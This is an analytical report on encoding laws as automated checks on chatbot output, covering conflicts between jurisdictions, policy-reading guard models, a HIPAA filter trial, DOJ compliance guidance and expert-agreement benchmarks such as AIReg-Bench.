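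$$O_{\text{US}}(x) \land F_{\text{EU}}(x)$$

If the company sends the records, it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, but withholding them risks a penalty for contempt of court. Citing the GDPR may not persuade the American judge, because the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign ban on disclosure doesn't take away an American court's power to order it.

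| Case | Action | European law | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | Publish | Unlawful in Germany | Lawful |
| Holocaust denial | Withhold | Lawful | Lawful |
| Court order | Send the records | Unlawful on the strict reading | Lawful |
| Court order | Withhold the records | Lawful | Unlawful |

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 48 bans disclosure without a treaty or only means that Europeans need not treat the foreign order as binding. The article expressly preserves the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data, and Article 49 permits some transfers that are necessary for legal claims. If that exception covers the French customer's records, and the company also has a legal basis for disclosing them, it can obey both laws. The judge might also accept a redacted copy, which would change what US law requires the company to do.

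A checker that encodes Article 48 as a flat ban would report that the conflicting laws can't both be obeyed, even where a lawyer might find a way to obey them. If the article were left out, the checker would miss the conflict and send the records.

### Why the usual tie-breakers fail between countries

Lawyers traditionally use three principles to resolve conflicts between rules. A higher law overrides a lower one, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a later rule overrides an earlier one. Under the first principle, an EU regulation overrides a conflicting German statute. Formal systems can encode these principles as priorities between rules, but *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of compliance research, found only two studies that took the timing of laws into account.

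The tie-breakers depend on a shared source of authority. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) draws on the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who held that each legal rule gets its validity from a higher rule, up to a basic norm that rests on no other. The GDPR and the American rules on court evidence belong to separate hierarchies, so neither is higher than the other. The GDPR is decades newer than the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, but it can't repeal them because the EU has no power over American courts. A specific European rule also doesn't create an exception to a general American one.

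Even inside the EU, courts can disagree about whose ruling takes priority. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) uses that dispute as a case study for a reasoning program called rio. The program finds the largest sets of rules that are consistent with one another, and can then keep the sets that rank highest under priorities the user supplies. The user has to decide which court should prevail, but can use rio to see what follows from each ranking.

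Legislators sometimes specify in a statute how it relates to another jurisdiction's law. The US Constitution places valid federal law above state law, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois let developers of the most advanced models meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. A program can encode this relationship because the statutes state it.

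### What a solver finds and what it misses

If both sides of the Article 48 conflict use the same variable $d$ for "send the records", the solver receives

$$d \land \lnot d$$

and reports that no action satisfies both rules. The solver check in the pipeline by Datla and colleagues also needs a shared variable, but their records store each requirement as free text, so something must first determine that two phrases describe the same act. They report no score for the check.

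Real statutes seldom share a vocabulary. The American rule might become $p$, "produce the records", and the European one $\lnot t$, "do not transfer personal data". The solver finds $p \land \lnot t$ consistent until someone adds the link

$$p \rightarrow t$$

which means that producing the records transfers personal data. That link holds only if the records contain personal data and the GDPR covers their transfer. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), which encodes financial statutes, treats a consistent result as a sign that the provisions contain no contradictions. But it can also mean that the encoder gave one act two names.

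Invented links between laws cause false reports of conflict. *Delta1 with LLM* (2026) illustrates conflicting regulations with a formula stating that a GDPR consent duty and a HIPAA disclosure duty together require data portability. Neither regulation contains this rule, yet the program reports an irreconcilable tension.

Language models can help find clauses that conflict even when their wording differs. A collection of 1,700 clauses has more than 1.4 million possible pairs, so the CLASH system first narrows them down. It adds a sentence of context to each clause, has a model write an imaginary clause that would contradict it, and ranks the real clauses partly by how closely they resemble the imaginary one. A model then screens the best matches, and a second check covers each remaining pair along with the text around it. CLASH's F1 scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 on two sets of workplace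 policies and one set of contracts, while simpler methods scored at most 0.34 in matched comparisons.

Those scores may not carry over to conflicts between the laws of two countries. For the workplace policies, As Sami and colleagues wrote the conflicting clauses themselves. Their search of unaltered documents provides stronger evidence. It confirmed five real contradictions, three in a university's regulations and two in a federal agency's personnel policies. Each contradiction was within one organization, whose documents presumably share much of their vocabulary.

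### The facts a checker often lacks

Two laws conflict only if both apply to the same exchange. That depends on where the user is, where the provider is established, and which law governs their interaction. The GDPR, for example, covers companies established in the EU and foreign companies that offer services to people there. A checker that receives only the text of a reply lacks this information. An IP address gives the user's rough location, but the user can disguise it.

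The language of a prompt is a poor substitute for a stated jurisdiction. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese on subjects such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When told to give only one answer, the models assumed US law in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and Chinese law in 53.3% of replies to Chinese ones. Without that instruction, they more often compared countries or spoke generally. The prompts were bare phrases rather than real questions, but a Chinese speaker in Germany asking a real question could easily leave out the country too.

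Even complete facts may not settle which law applies. In the accident case from *Silicon Formalism*, the victim has suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and lost enjoyment of life. If the crash happens in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, a Wyoming court applies the law of the place of the accident, and Kansas law caps the award at $250,000. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the closest connection, here Nebraska because both people live there, and Nebraska law allows the full amount. A checker would need to know which court will hear the case.

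*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction for Europe, where one regulation determines which court may hear many cross-border cases and another determines which country's law governs a contract. *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether the EU's choice-of-law rules for non-contractual claims cover damages under the GDPR, since those rules exclude violations of privacy.

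These rules also mostly concern private disputes. A German criminal court applies German criminal law, so no choice-of-law rule would settle the Holocaust-denial example.

### What experiments have measured

Researchers have published few experiments on conflicts between jurisdictions. The closest ones test whether a model can identify the right law, but none tests what the model does when every available output is unlawful.

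When given the facts, current models can do very well at choosing which jurisdiction's law applies. In the accident experiment, GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law every time, while 61 federal judges did so in 52% of cases. The model was given the court's location, the findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the legal authorities, all of which a live checker would have to get from another source.

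Models do worse from memory. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked models for three Medicaid income limits in each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's figure on both of two attempts for 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. For example, GPT gave New York's limit for infants when asked for New Mexico's. Feng used minimal reasoning settings and supplied no documents, so these results don't show how well a checker would do with the correct statute in its prompt.

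*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law. The last column shows how often a model correctly matched all three jurisdictions to conclusions from a common list.

| Model | One jurisdiction at a time | Matching all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 40.5% |

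Yang and colleagues conclude that models know the rules but lose track of which country they belong to. The evidence for this is weaker than the gap suggests. They kept only questions on which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a third model had agreed, so it is odd that newer GPT and Gemini models failed most of the matching questions. GPT-5.6 matched each jurisdiction correctly only about 48% of the time. A model that only swapped two countries would still get the third right, so the answer format may explain some of the failures.

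### Separate rule sets and escalation

A company can avoid many of the drawbacks of applying the strictest rule everywhere by keeping a separate rule set for each country and applying only the sets relevant to each exchange. Public Holocaust denial would then violate the German rules, but the company could follow its own policy where only the American rules applied. In the EU, a platform needs national rule sets as well as a common one. As Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, the Digital Services Act treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law or any member state's law that is compatible with EU law.

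If the location is missing, Wang and Suresh recommend asking for it or stating which country the answer assumes. The system could check a reply against every plausible rule set and ask only when the verdicts differ.

Keeping a separate rule set for each jurisdiction stops working when one jurisdiction's law applies beyond its borders. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't prevent a national court from ordering a platform to remove unlawful content worldwide. A platform under such an order can't comply by hiding the content only from users in that court's country.

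When one law requires what another forbids, the system should pass the case to a lawyer, along with both provisions, the known facts and the deadline. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes that software agents settle their priorities before deployment. That suits a shop assistant with two duties at the same hour. But a company that ranks American court orders above the GDPR has decided in advance to break European law, and it shouldn't make that decision in a configuration file. Court orders usually allow time for a lawyer to review them, but the system still has to track the deadline, because withholding the records while waiting for advice can itself violate the order.

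### Can AI absorb overlapping rules?

In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* (Lawfare, November 2026), Healey and Pearl argue that harmonizing cybersecurity rules has never been less important. They expect AI to remove much of the "harmonization tax", their term for the cost of dealing with rules that are duplicative, conflicting, misaligned, overly detailed or burdensome. Most of this, they think, won't require the most advanced systems. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, likewise expect future systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision.

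Representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors told a US government watchdog that conflicting and redundant rules made their work much harder, according to *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026).

The optimistic argument is convincing for redundant rules. If three regulators want reports of the same data breach on different forms, a model can fill in all three, and a company that meets the earliest deadline meets the others too. AI can also lower a company's costs when one country permits what another forbids, by tracking many countries' rules so that the company doesn't have to apply the strictest one everywhere.

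AI helps much less with the American court order. A model could find a relevant treaty, draft a request to narrow the order, or identify a GDPR exception that a lawyer had missed. If none of these works, reducing the cost of paperwork doesn't help, because the company still can't both send and withhold the same records. Healey and Pearl qualify their claim with "mostly" in their title, and they single out duplicative and burdensome rules as the ones where AI will help most. If governments stopped coordinating because of their argument, companies would be left with the conflicts that only courts and lawmakers can remove.

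## Running the rules as checks on a model's output

Once a company has decided which law applies and how to read it, a checker has to apply the rule to each reply, usually while a user waits. The checker may be a few lines of code, a single language model, or several models that produce arguments about the reply before one of them outputs a verdict.

### A timer for the three-hour reminder

Ordinary code suits California's reminder clause because a computer can measure time exactly. In plain words, the check is:

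```
IF    today is before January 1, 2027
AND   the account belongs to a known minor
AND   the conversation is continuing
AND   three hours have passed since it began or since the last reminder
THEN  show the reminder and record the time
```

This check takes almost no computation and adds no noticeable delay, but the timer should run in the app and show the reminder even when no reply is due. If the program checks the time only when the chatbot replies, a child who gets one reply after two hours and 59 minutes and the next one 20 minutes later will see the reminder 19 minutes late.

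The second line depends on whether the operator knows the user is a minor, which the timer can't establish. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this knowledge may depend on what information the operator collects. Two companies that collect different information could therefore run identical code and remind very different shares of their young users.

### A model's verdict on the reasonable-person clause

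The clause on misled users needs judgment, so the simplest checker is a general language model. Its prompt should contain the clause, the company's recorded reading of it, the sign-up page, a description of the intended users, and the conversation so far. The model answers "misled", "not misled" or "unsure" and quotes the passage it based the answer on. Ordinary code then shows the notice unless the answer is "not misled".

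The chatbot that plays a nurse for care-home residents with memory loss might write that it has just come home from a night shift. If the company has adopted the intended-user reading, the model checking this message should answer "misled". If the prompt leaves out who the users are, the same model could reasonably answer "not misled", because the sign-up page calls the product an AI.

The company also has to decide how sure the model must be. Let $p$ be the probability that the law requires a notice, $c$ the cost of showing an unnecessary one, and $L$ the cost of omitting a necessary one. Showing the notice is cheaper on average when

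$$p > \frac{c}{c + L}$$

If an unnecessary notice costs the company $1 in annoyance and a missing one costs $1,000, the minimum damages for an injured user, the company should show the notice whenever the probability that it is required exceeds about 0.1%. Models probably can't estimate such small probabilities reliably, which strengthens the case for showing the notice in every conversation. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests the same conservative approach. The model's verdict is then mainly useful for reviewing old conversations in which the notice failed to appear.

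For vague duties without such a harmless default, the quality of the model's verdict matters much more.

### Guard models with fixed categories

Older guard models, like Meta's Llama Guard 3, sort text into categories of harm that their developers chose before training, such as violence, hate and self-harm. These models are fast and good at detecting the harms they were built for, but their categories don't include most legal duties.

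In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) measured the problem using DynaBench, a test of 543 conversations that each come with a written policy. The policies contain a median of ten rules, such as a ban on discounts or a 60-day limit on returns. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1% on DynaBench, even after they added a custom category called "Policy Violations", compared with an average of 72.1% on six ordinary safety tests. WildGuard, another fixed-category model, had an F1 of 20.9% on DynaBench and averaged 80.0% on the safety tests.

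A guard with fixed categories can help enforce SB 243 by flagging replies that encourage self-harm, but it has no category for a missing notice.

### Guard models that read the rules

Newer guard models receive the rules along with the text they judge, so a company can change a rule without retraining the model. DynaGuard, which Hoover and colleagues trained to work this way, scored 73.1% on DynaBench. Guard models with fixed categories scored much lower, but GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general model from 2024 with no special training for the task, scored only three points lower.

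In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) compared the accuracy and speed of several small models on two sets of written policies. They made DynaBench harder by shuffling the rules and sometimes removing the rule the reply had broken. They measured delays by running one check at a time on a data-center chip.

| Model | Type | Accuracy, GuardSet-X | Accuracy, harder DynaBench | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
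| Qwen3-4B | General model | 76% | 63% | 0.24 s |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | General model that reasons in writing first | 77% | 65% | 8.4 s |
| DynaGuard-4B | Policy-reading guard | 81% | 59% | 0.23 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | Policy-reading guard | 82% | 72% | 1.3 s |
| LPG-4B | Policy-reading guard with compressed reasoning | 97% | 72% | 0.75 s |

LPG is much faster than the model that reasons in writing because it reasons in ten internal steps that it never writes out. Its big lead on GuardSet-X is less impressive because its training data included other examples from the same collection. On the harder DynaBench, it did no better than DynaGuard-8B. On PolicyGuardBench, which Li and his co-authors describe as new to their model, LPG's F1 was 78% and DynaGuard-4B's was 77%, while GPT-4o, a much larger general model, reached 88%. A company that can afford a strong general model may not need a specialized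 guard for accuracy, though it may still want one for speed or to keep conversations on its own machines.

The order of the rules also affected the verdicts, although it has no bearing on whether a reply obeys them. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on GuardSet-X fell from 82% to 74% when the researchers reordered the rules. In a related test, the model often gave the same verdict after they deleted the rule that the reply had broken. *SingGuard* (2026) attributes such failures to guards learning to link a text's surface features to a fixed label instead of applying the rules. It trains its own guard on the same content under different rules, with the correct label recomputed each time.

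One remedy is to check each rule separately. Hoover and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4o to label their training data, because general models judge best when given one rule at a time. A company with 14 rules would pay for 14 checks per reply, though it could run them at the same time.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, writes out its reasoning about whatever policy it receives. It is free to download, and the larger of its two versions fits on a single H100, a data-center chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models received several moderation policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The two versions got 46.3% and 43.6% of cases right. OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking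 got 43.2%, and its internal checker got 52.2%.

These figures understate accuracy on individual policies. If each case had five policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right in about 47% of cases. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the accuracy per policy can't be calculated. But errors would add up in the same way for a chatbot that must obey several laws at once.

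OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models are too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content gets the slower check, and sometimes runs that check after the user has seen the reply. If a small classifier misses a violation, the slower model never sees it. And a check that runs after the user has seen the reply can't prevent a disclosure that the law forbids.

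*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) takes even more time on each case. One model argues that a reply breaks the policy and another defends the reply, usually for two rounds, using passages that a search program found in the policy documents. A third model then scores the reply from 1 to 3 for its threat to the rules and from 1 to 3 for its practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

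The debate adds little to the scores on ordinary safety tests, where CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy and WildGuard, a single trained classifier, 86%. CourtGuard's advantage is that users can swap the policy. Given Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, it classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, as did gpt-oss-safeguard. A legal expert also agreed with it on 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases under EU law. The expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts instead of deciding the cases independently, which makes agreement more likely.

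### Linking the rules to the facts

Systems that search a statute for the passage most similar to a case can easily miss an exception. *GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a regulation that requires companies to delete certain records within 24 hours, while a separate paragraph exempts records kept for audits. If a company deletes an audit record after 36 hours, a checker that retrieves only the deadline will wrongly report a violation.

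GraphCompliance turns the regulation into a graph. Each requirement is a node with a subject, a condition, a constraint and a context, and links connect it to definitions, exceptions and other provisions. A language model turns the facts into a second graph, which contains people, things and events. Another model adds legal roles. For example, it labels a firm that handles data on behalf of a retailer a "processor", the GDPR's term. The system then picks the ten requirements that best fit the facts and adds the provisions linked to each. A small trained model scores each requirement against the facts, and the highest score decides the verdict.

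The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Chung and colleagues use to score the system, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

| Task | GPT-5 with ordinary search | GraphCompliance without the linked provisions | GraphCompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match EU directives with the UK laws that implement them | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.802 |
| Find the disclosures that GDPR Article 13 requires in privacy policies | 0.612 | 0.648 | 0.682 |
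| Find conflicting contract clauses | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.793 |

The middle column suggests that following the links helps. But none of the tasks involves judging whether a chatbot's reply is lawful, and GPT-5, unlike GraphCompliance, had no training on these tasks. A company would also need labeled examples for every new regulation, and a law as recent as SB 243 has hardly any. Most graph systems have been evaluated on a single policy, as *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026) points out, whereas a chatbot may have to satisfy several.

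### A trial with three HIPAA rules

Datla and colleagues tested whether rules from their extraction pipeline work in a running system. They installed three HIPAA rules as output filters on an assistant. One restricts patient information to permitted uses, one bars the use of genetic information to set insurance terms, and one requires disclosure when somebody has paid for marketing. They then sent the assistant 60 prompts with and without the filters, and a language model judged whether each reply broke a rule.

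| Prompts | Violations without filters | Violations with filters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmless | 2% | 0% |
| 20 with disguised wording | 58% | 8% |
| 20 that combine several requests | 42% | 6% |
| All 60 | 34% | 5% |

Some of these rates can't come from a single run. With one verdict on each of 20 prompts, every rate would be a multiple of 5%, but the reported rates include 2%, 58%, 42%, 8% and 6%. Under ordinary rounding, producing all the figures takes at least five verdicts per prompt, and five runs would fit them exactly. The paper doesn't give the number of runs. Even with five, the sample would contain only 20 different prompts of each kind.

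The drop from 34% to 5% is large enough that it probably reflects a real effect, at least on these prompts. It shows that a machine-extracted rule can work as a filter. Datla and colleagues compared the filters only with no filters, so it is unclear whether extraction contributed anything. A single handwritten instruction to protect patient information might have worked as well.

The trial's results also don't include how many lawful replies the filters blocked, and an assistant that refuses every request would have had no violations. The judge compared each reply with the extracted rule rather than with HIPAA, so a mistake in the rule would not have shown up as a violation. The trial covered only three of the 31 HIPAA rules that the pipeline had marked as checkable from inputs and outputs, so it provides little evidence about rules with nested exceptions or about what happens when dozens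 of filters run together.

### What goes wrong when a statute becomes a classifier rule

A classifier receives a limited amount of text and returns a label. Statutes don't fit this format well, so companies often leave something out to make them fit.

Exceptions are easy to drop because they take up space and matter only occasionally. GraphCompliance was designed to keep them, but its scoring model accepts only 512 tokens (usually fewer than 400 English words) for the facts, the requirement and all linked provisions together. The highest-scoring requirement decides the verdict, so an exception cut off from that requirement can't change the verdict by lowering another score. Systems that search for relevant passages, such as CourtGuard, can also miss an exception if it uses different words from the reply. For example, a search based on a conversation about dragons could easily miss SB 243's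 exclusion for video-game bots.

Companies can also miss violations when they translate a law into a general category of harm. CourtGuard, for example, adds a score for the threat to the rules to a score for practical danger. A companion chatbot that omits a required reminder clearly breaks the law and deserves a 3 for the threat to the rules, but it might get only a 1 for danger because one missing reminder poses little practical danger. The total of 4 makes the reply "borderline". A lawful but alarming answer about poisons could get the same total, with a 1 for the rules and a 3 for danger. A possible violation that scores 2 for the rules and 1 for danger counts as safe. A legal checker should keep the two scores separate.

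Sometimes the text of a reply isn't enough to determine whether it is lawful. "The biopsy was benign" may be a proper answer to the patient but an unlawful disclosure to a neighbor. The HIPAA rule on permitted uses in Datla and colleagues' trial depends on facts like the recipient's identity. A checker for such a rule needs the user's verified identity and permissions from another system, and it should return "unknown" when they are missing.

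Many checkers produce a score and compare it with a threshold. Chung and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best correlation on a set of development examples. For the contract task, that set contained only ten real conflicts, so a few unusual contracts could have moved the threshold considerably. Choosing a threshold this way is a sensible engineering decision, but it doesn't define what the law means by "reasonable" or "misled". If the company changes the threshold to reduce complaints, it changes which replies go out without reconsidering the law.

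The last common failure is blocking lawful replies, and it gets worse when violations are rare. On a set of responses to sophisticated attacks, one version of CourtGuard caught 95.7% of unsafe responses and correctly passed 89.1% of safe ones. If it performed equally well on 10,000 ordinary replies, ten of which broke the law, it would catch nine or ten violations and wrongly flag about 1,090 lawful replies. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than attacks, so the real number of false alarms should be lower. But even a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of lawful replies would produce about ten false alarms for every violation. Suleymanov and colleagues themselves warn that a badly defined or overly broad policy could lead to automated over-censorship.

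### Choosing what happens next

Blocking is only one response to a violation, and for some duties it is the wrong one.

| Action | A suitable case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | It would disclose a patient's records to a stranger | The user gets no answer |
| Rewrite it | One sentence breaks a rule and the rest is useful | The new version may break another rule |
| Add a notice | SB 243 requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial | A notice can't make an unlawful disclosure lawful |
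| Send it to a person | Two countries' laws seem to conflict | The user may wait for hours |
| Log it only | The company is testing a new check | The reply has already gone out |

The choice should depend on what the provision requires. SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. A filter that replaces the chatbot's reply to such a user with an error message may prevent a harmful answer, but the user doesn't get the referral. The system should show the referral first and then decide what to do with the reply.

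Rewriting works better when the checker's output includes an explanation of what was wrong. Hoover and colleagues used DynaGuard to check a small model's answers to requests with precise formatting instructions, then passed its explanations back to the model for a second attempt. The share of correct answers rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three other guard models produced no improvement. More than a third of the answers were still wrong, so the system also needs to check the rewritten reply, limit the number of attempts, and have a safe reply to fall back on.

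### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer can't tell from the label "unsafe" alone whether a flag is right. The reviewer also needs the provision as it stood at the time, its exceptions, the company's recorded interpretation of it, the conversation, and any outside facts the checker used, such as an age flag. LPG's verdicts help because each one names the clause the reply supposedly broke.

Written explanations can save reviewers time, but they aren't proof. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy it received. In an example from Hoover and colleagues, one rule requires a new line after every two sentences. DynaGuard's explanation describes the reply as having two sentences, each on a new line, but ends with the wrong conclusion that the reply follows the rule. A reviewer who reads only the conclusion would miss the mistake.

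Reviewers should also see a random sample of the replies that passed, because the flagged replies don't include violations the checker missed. Keeping those conversations could conflict with privacy duties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes this risk in monitoring for suicidal thoughts, which may involve storing sensitive mental health information. A company may need to limit access to the logs and delete them on a schedule.

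### When the law changes

Datla and colleagues point out that a company can rerun their pipeline on an amended document without retraining anything. But somebody must also review the recorded readings, update the prompts and code, generate new test cases, and run the old and new checkers on the same saved conversations. Every changed verdict should correspond to a change in the law, and if an amendment changes no verdicts, the tests don't cover it.

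The designs take different amounts of work to update when a rule is amended. A programmer can edit a timer in minutes. A policy-reading guard needs new text and a test that it follows that text. GraphCompliance needs an updated graph and perhaps new labeled examples, and a fixed-category guard may need retraining.

The rules must also come from the final text of the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier version of SB 243 that required a reminder at least every three hours for every user. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments removed that requirement for users not known to be minors. The same analysis describes a notice "at the beginning" of an interaction, but the notice clause of the enacted law doesn't contain those words. A language model that learned about the bill from these documents could write a plausible rule that was never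 part of the law.

When Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, operators will stop running the old timer code, but they should keep it. A lawsuit over a missing reminder in December 2026 will depend on the rule in force that month, and the company will want to show what its system did.

### Who answers for errors

On December 3, 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo creates no new legal duties and doesn't require any particular technology or testing method. Unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for willful participation and willful blindness, as they do under existing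 law.

Companies should be ready to explain what their AI may do, which tools they use to track risks, and how management learns of incidents and responds. The memo says that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" are not enough on their own to show that a program is effective. A company that merely adds "comply with SB 243" to its chatbot's prompt would therefore have a weak defense. Prosecutors may give credit to a program that failed to prevent misconduct if the company gave it suitable resources, and it counts strongly in a company's favor if it detects misconduct early, fixes the problem, and reports it to the authorities.

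This makes logs valuable, but only to companies that read them. Logging thousands of flagged violations and investigating none of them could look a lot like willful blindness.

The guidance concerns criminal cases, and a company can owe damages without committing a crime. Hoover and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which had to honor a refund its chatbot mistakenly offered. Under SB 243, an injured user can sue over a violation without proving that the operator meant to break the law. The duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot available in California, even if another company built the checker. The operator may be able to recover some of its losses from that company under their contract, but it remains liable to the user.

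## Testing a check against experts and against a changed rule

A company that has to defend its checker to a prosecutor or in a user's lawsuit needs evidence that the checker gets the law right. The usual evidence is a score comparing the checker's answers with experts' answers. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agreed with each other and how common violations were in the test. Even a high score doesn't show whether the checker used the rule. A tester can find that out only by changing the rule and seeing whether the checker's answers change to match.

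### How experts' answers become gold labels

To make gold labels, researchers usually write instructions, train a few expert annotators on practice cases, and have two or more of them judge each case separately. They then combine the answers into one label by taking the majority or median, letting a senior reviewer decide, or asking the annotators to discuss the case until they agree. The final label doesn't show whether the annotators were unanimous or split.

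Errors in the labels limit what a score can show. Suppose a panel of experts gets one label in ten wrong. A checker that applied the law perfectly would score 90%, and a checker that scored 97% would have to repeat most of the panel's mistakes. Nobody knows the panel's true error rate, but frequent disagreement among the experts suggests that it isn't zero.

Agreement statistics can also mislead. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts checked 15 facts that an AI tool had taken from the documentation of two open-source systems. They accepted the tool's answer 62 times out of 72, yet Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement. When 86% of answers are "yes", two people who answer at random in that proportion agree about 76% of the time, so even frequent agreement may barely exceed chance. Studies should therefore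 report plain percentages alongside kappa or alpha.

The same five experts did disagree about one legal question, the risk level of one system under the AI Act. Three chose high risk, one chose prohibited, and one couldn't tell. Two of the five commented that the documentation alone didn't support the rule on biometric categorization that decided the answer. A missing fact may therefore have caused the split, and more legal training would not have resolved it.

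### Legal experts and 120 fictional systems

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is a public test of whether language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act as legal experts do. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write some. The model invented systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. It then read one article of the Act, devised subtle ways for a system to breach it, and wrote an excerpt of documentation that fitted the planned breach without stating it. The researchers aimed for a third of the 120 excerpts to describe compliant systems.

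Six annotators, ranging from law students to qualified lawyers, attended a training session on the Act. Three annotators scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability that the system complies with the article) to 5 (very high probability) and wrote a short justification. The median of the three scores became the gold label. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per excerpt, so the 360 scores would have taken about 120 hours.

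Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who scored systematically low and one who scored systematically high. Without them, alpha would have been about 0.79. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how strict to be, and annotators can differ on that even when they notice the same faults. The researchers kept both annotators because dropping people after seeing their answers would have made the experts look more united than they were.

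Three legal experts scored one credit-scoring excerpt for risk management, giving it 1, 5 and 5. The gold label is the median, 5, which means the system very probably complies. Measured against that label, a model that answers 1 makes the largest possible error, even though one of the experts gave the same answer.

AIReg-Bench is useful here because it compares models with several legal experts on a real statute and reports how much the experts disagreed. However, it tests how models read documents, not chatbot replies, and the articles it covers (9, 10, 12, 14 and 15) contain almost no duties that a reply alone could violate.

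### Ten models compared with the median expert

The models received the same articles, system descriptions and excerpts as the annotators, who could also look things up. Marino and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. If the model's score is $i$ and the experts' median is $j$, the credit is

$$1 - \frac{(i-j)^2}{16}$$

An answer one point off gets 94% of the credit, and an answer four points off gets none.

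| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as experts | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
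| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.863, but it matched the experts' score exactly on only 60% of excerpts. It was within one point on 113 of the 120, and kappa's weighting penalizes such small differences lightly. A one-point difference still matters if a company treats 4 as a pass and 3 as a fail.

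The direction of the errors matters more to a company than kappa does. When o3 mini disagreed with the experts, it nearly always rated the system as more compliant than they did, so a company relying on it would approve systems that lawyers doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to rate systems as less compliant than the experts did, which would mostly cause extra work. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" reduced its average overestimate from 0.46 to 0.13 points, but its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722. The harsher prompt lowered the scores without making the model better at distinguishing compliant systems from noncompliant ones.

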